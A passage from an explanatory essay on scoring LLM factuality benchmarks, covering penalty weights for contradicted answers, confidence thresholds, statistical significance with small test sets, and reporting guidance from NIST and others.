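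The standard error of the gap between the two means would be smallest if the models' scores rose and fell together perfectly. It would then equal the difference between the models' own standard errors, 0.157 − 0.090, or about 0.07. This is still larger than the 0.06 gap, so no pairing of the answers could make the gap significant.

A much larger test could. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

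n = 7.85 × variance of the difference / difference²

For a gap of 0.06, this comes to about 7,100 questions if the two models' scores are unrelated, and about 4,000 if their correlation is 0.5. (In Miller's example, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. That figure uses a variance of 1/9, but Miller's assumed correlation gives 1/12, which would lower it to about 730.) Using 4,000 questions to find out which of these two models has the slightly better average would be wasteful, when 100 were enough to show that their answers are very different.

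### Is there still a case for a single number?

A hospital buying a chatbot has to pick one, and a leaderboard has to put some model at the top, but a table of rates doesn't settle either choice. If the publisher doesn't combine the rates into one score, readers will rank the models themselves, probably by whichever column comes first.

Agreeing on a single score in advance also makes it harder to cheat, because a developer that can choose among six measures will advertise the one on which its model does best. And if the score matches what users want from the model, as in the quiz where a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, averaging loses nothing important.

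Users want different things. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may mainly want to avoid missing strong candidates, and another to filter out weak ones, so no single score could rank the software correctly for both.

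A score has to weigh supported answers against contradicted ones only when one model has more of both than another, as Gemini Pro does. The practical solution is for evaluators to keep the single number but state its main assumption and let readers adjust it.

### How many right answers make up for a wrong one?

That assumption is the penalty weight, λ (lambda), the number of supported answers it takes to offset one contradicted answer. The score is then:

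score = e − λc

With a λ of 0, only supported answers count. With a λ of 1, the two kinds cancel one for one, as they do in Hasan's mean and in the net score of Jackson and colleagues. Gemini Pro and Mistral-7B tie when their scores are equal:

0.22 − 0.43λ = 0.01 − 0.25λ

This gives a λ of 0.21/0.18, or about 1.17, above which Mistral-7B overtakes Gemini Pro. Gemini Pro also falls behind Llama 3 at a λ of 1.22 and behind GPT-4 at 4.4.

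Choosing λ is the same as choosing where to put neutral on the scale from 1 to 5. If neutral counts as x, λ is (x − 1)/(5 − x), so a neutral score of 3 means a λ of 1, and a score of 4 means a λ of 3. But it is much easier to discuss how many right answers make up for a wrong one than whether neutral should be worth 3 or 4.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* connects the penalty to confidence. Suppose a model thinks its answer has a probability p of being right. It gains 1 point if it is right and loses λ if it is wrong, so on average answering earns p − λ(1 − p). Saying "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Call this threshold t, and rearrange:

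λ = t/(1 − t)

If users want answers only when the model is at least 90% sure, the matching penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9. For 75% it is 3, although the paper prints 2, which by its own formula matches a threshold of about 67%. Someone who doesn't know what λ should be may find it easier to say how sure they would want an adviser to be before answering.

This table shows 100 × (e − λc) for Hasan's four models:

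| λ | Matching confidence threshold | Gemini Pro | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.5 | −11.5 | −12.5 | −19 |
| 1 | 50% | −21 | −24 | −25 | −38 |
| 2 | 67% | −64 | −49 | −50 | −76 |
| 3 | 75% | −107 | −74 | −75 | −114 |
| 9 | 90% | −365 | −224 | −225 | −342 |

Gemini Pro goes from first to last as the penalty rises. A leaderboard could publish a table like this one or let readers set λ with a slider. It could also list the values of λ at which the order changes.

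It should also mark where the ranking is uncertain. With 100 questions, Gemini Pro's lead over Mistral-7B is statistically significant only if λ is below about 0.5, and Mistral-7B's lead is significant only if λ is above about 4.8. Between those values, the evidence is too weak to rank them. Hasan's mean uses a λ of 1, which falls in this range.

Negative scores also matter, because a model that declined every question would score 0 at any λ. Gemini Pro scores above 0 only if λ is below 0.51, and Mistral-7B only if it is below 0.04. If someone minds a wrong answer more than about 0.51 times as much as they value a right one, all four models score worse for them than a model that declined every question. A ranking doesn't show this, because it always puts some model first.

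The same kind of flip can happen with current models. If Gemini 4 Argon answered 60% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly (its accuracy is at most 66%), it would get under 2% wrong. It would then score higher than Claude Fable 5.2, which gets 79% right and 12% wrong, once λ passed about 1.8.

### Should the model know the penalty?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that each question should include a sentence stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer. Exams for people have long done something similar. Several Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and the instructions state the penalty. By contrast, nine of the ten popular AI tests that the paper reviewed marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

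If the instructions state the threshold, one model could be the best at every threshold, because it can guess more when the penalty for a wrong answer is low and abstain more when it is high. If the threshold isn't stated, each model can't adjust to it, so models that guess more will do better under a low penalty and models that abstain more will do better under a high one.

Hasan's prompts didn't mention a penalty, so the table above shows only how the models' existing answers would score. If the prompt had included a nine-point penalty for wrong answers, Gemini Pro might have declined many of the 43 questions on which the passages contradicted its answers, or it might have answered them anyway. Finding out requires running the test again at several thresholds, with the penalty stated in the prompt, and checking whether the share of wrong answers falls as the penalty rises.

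The confidence rule also fits short-answer tests better than NLI tests, because it assumes that answers worth 0 points are admissions of ignorance. In an NLI test, a neutral answer can be a definite but false claim, which the score doesn't penalize at any λ.

No single λ suits all mistakes either. According to the paper, the ideal penalty would depend on the real harm, which varies with the question and the user, but setting it that way is impractical for a general test. An organisation testing models for its own use can do better, because it knows which mistakes would hurt it. The health office in Sorrel Bay could set a high penalty for wrong case numbers and a low one for wrong clinic opening dates.

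### When is a steady model the better choice?

Whether Hasan is right to favour steady, moderate quality over unpredictable quality depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how many wrong answers the user catches before acting on them.

Suppose users catch a share q of the contradicted answers and ignore them. Only the rest do harm, so the score becomes e − λ(1 − q)c. If q is the same for both models, Gemini Pro scores higher than Mistral-7B whenever λ(1 − q) is below 1.17.

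| Penalty weight (λ) | Share users must catch for Gemini Pro to lead | Share users must catch for Gemini Pro to be worth using |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 49% |
| 3 | 61% | 83% |
| 5 | 77% | 90% |
| 9 | 87% | 94% |

If one wrong case number does as much harm as five right ones do good, the health office would have to catch 77% of the mistakes before Gemini Pro became the better of the two options, and 90% before it became better than using nothing. Between 77% and 90%, Gemini Pro would be better than the other option but worse than using nothing.

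These figures unrealistically assume that checking is free and that users never reject a right answer. If the office looked up every answer in a reliable source, it would catch all the mistakes but need 100 checks to confirm 22 useful answers. That makes sense only if a check costs less than about a fifth of what a right answer is worth. With Mistral-7B, 100 checks would confirm only one useful answer.

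A model with a split profile suits people who can easily check its answers. A programmer who runs a suggested command in a test environment finds out at once whether it works. A reader who asks about an outbreak in 2019 cannot test the answer this way, and fluent wrong answers look just like right ones. The Princeton researchers similarly argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone.

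They also point out that safety engineers may prefer a system with frequent harmless failures to one with rare catastrophic ones. By that reasoning, a steady model is attractive if its failures are vague or irrelevant answers that nobody would act on. But Hasan's steadier models still had many contradicted answers. A model with 100 neutral answers and no contradictions would be a much better example of a mediocre but safe model, and it would beat Gemini Pro at any λ above 0.51.

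### What does the published guidance recommend?

Published advice agrees on error bars and has gradually moved towards more detail. In 2024, Miller advised printing the number of questions and the standard error with every score, adding the number of groups if the questions are related, and reporting paired differences between models. This format doesn't include the contradiction rate, but it happens to provide enough information to calculate it for a test with three labels. In Miller's format, Gemini Pro's mean would appear as 2.58, with (0.157) underneath and the 100 questions alongside. Multiplying 0.157 by √100 gives the SD of 1.57, and the mean and SD together give rates of 22% supported and 43% contradicted.

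Bowyer and colleagues accept that Miller's method works for tests with thousands of questions. They dispute its use on small tests, which are becoming more common because expert-written questions are expensive. They also warn that a large test often consists of small parts, so an evaluator who reports results by topic is again working with small samples.

NIST has published two documents on the subject in 2026. The first is a voluntary draft guide to automated tests, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented for public comment in January. It is mainly for technical staff who run such tests. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends that organisations give confidence intervals or standard errors and claim no more than a test can support. According to the Princeton comment, the draft also suggests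 that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results".

The Princeton researchers want the guide to go further. They ask for the variation between runs on each task, the worst outcomes and the distribution of error severity, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Much of their evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, and an agent can do serious damage with one wrong action. But a rate of contradicted answers is a simple version of the same idea, and evaluators can calculate it from the labels the grader has already produced.

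The second NIST document, from February, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. It argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their intervals and the assumptions it makes. It favours statistical models that estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system. These models usually give narrower intervals but require more assumptions. They would also need adapting for three labels, since the published examples treat each answer as either right or wrong.

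The guide published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives its most detailed advice on graders. It recommends comparing automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample and checking the grader for bias. It also recommends measuring the components of a skill separately, which is a good reason to report separate rates of supported and contradicted answers. The guide does not cover how to interpret the results.

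In practice, evaluators report far less than this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. About 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt. For 98% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

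Reuel and colleagues' system keeps headline scores and links each one to the evidence behind it. A reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics test, can find out that this is its accuracy on one part of a version called MATH-500. A factuality leaderboard could similarly show the mean and link it to the three counts.
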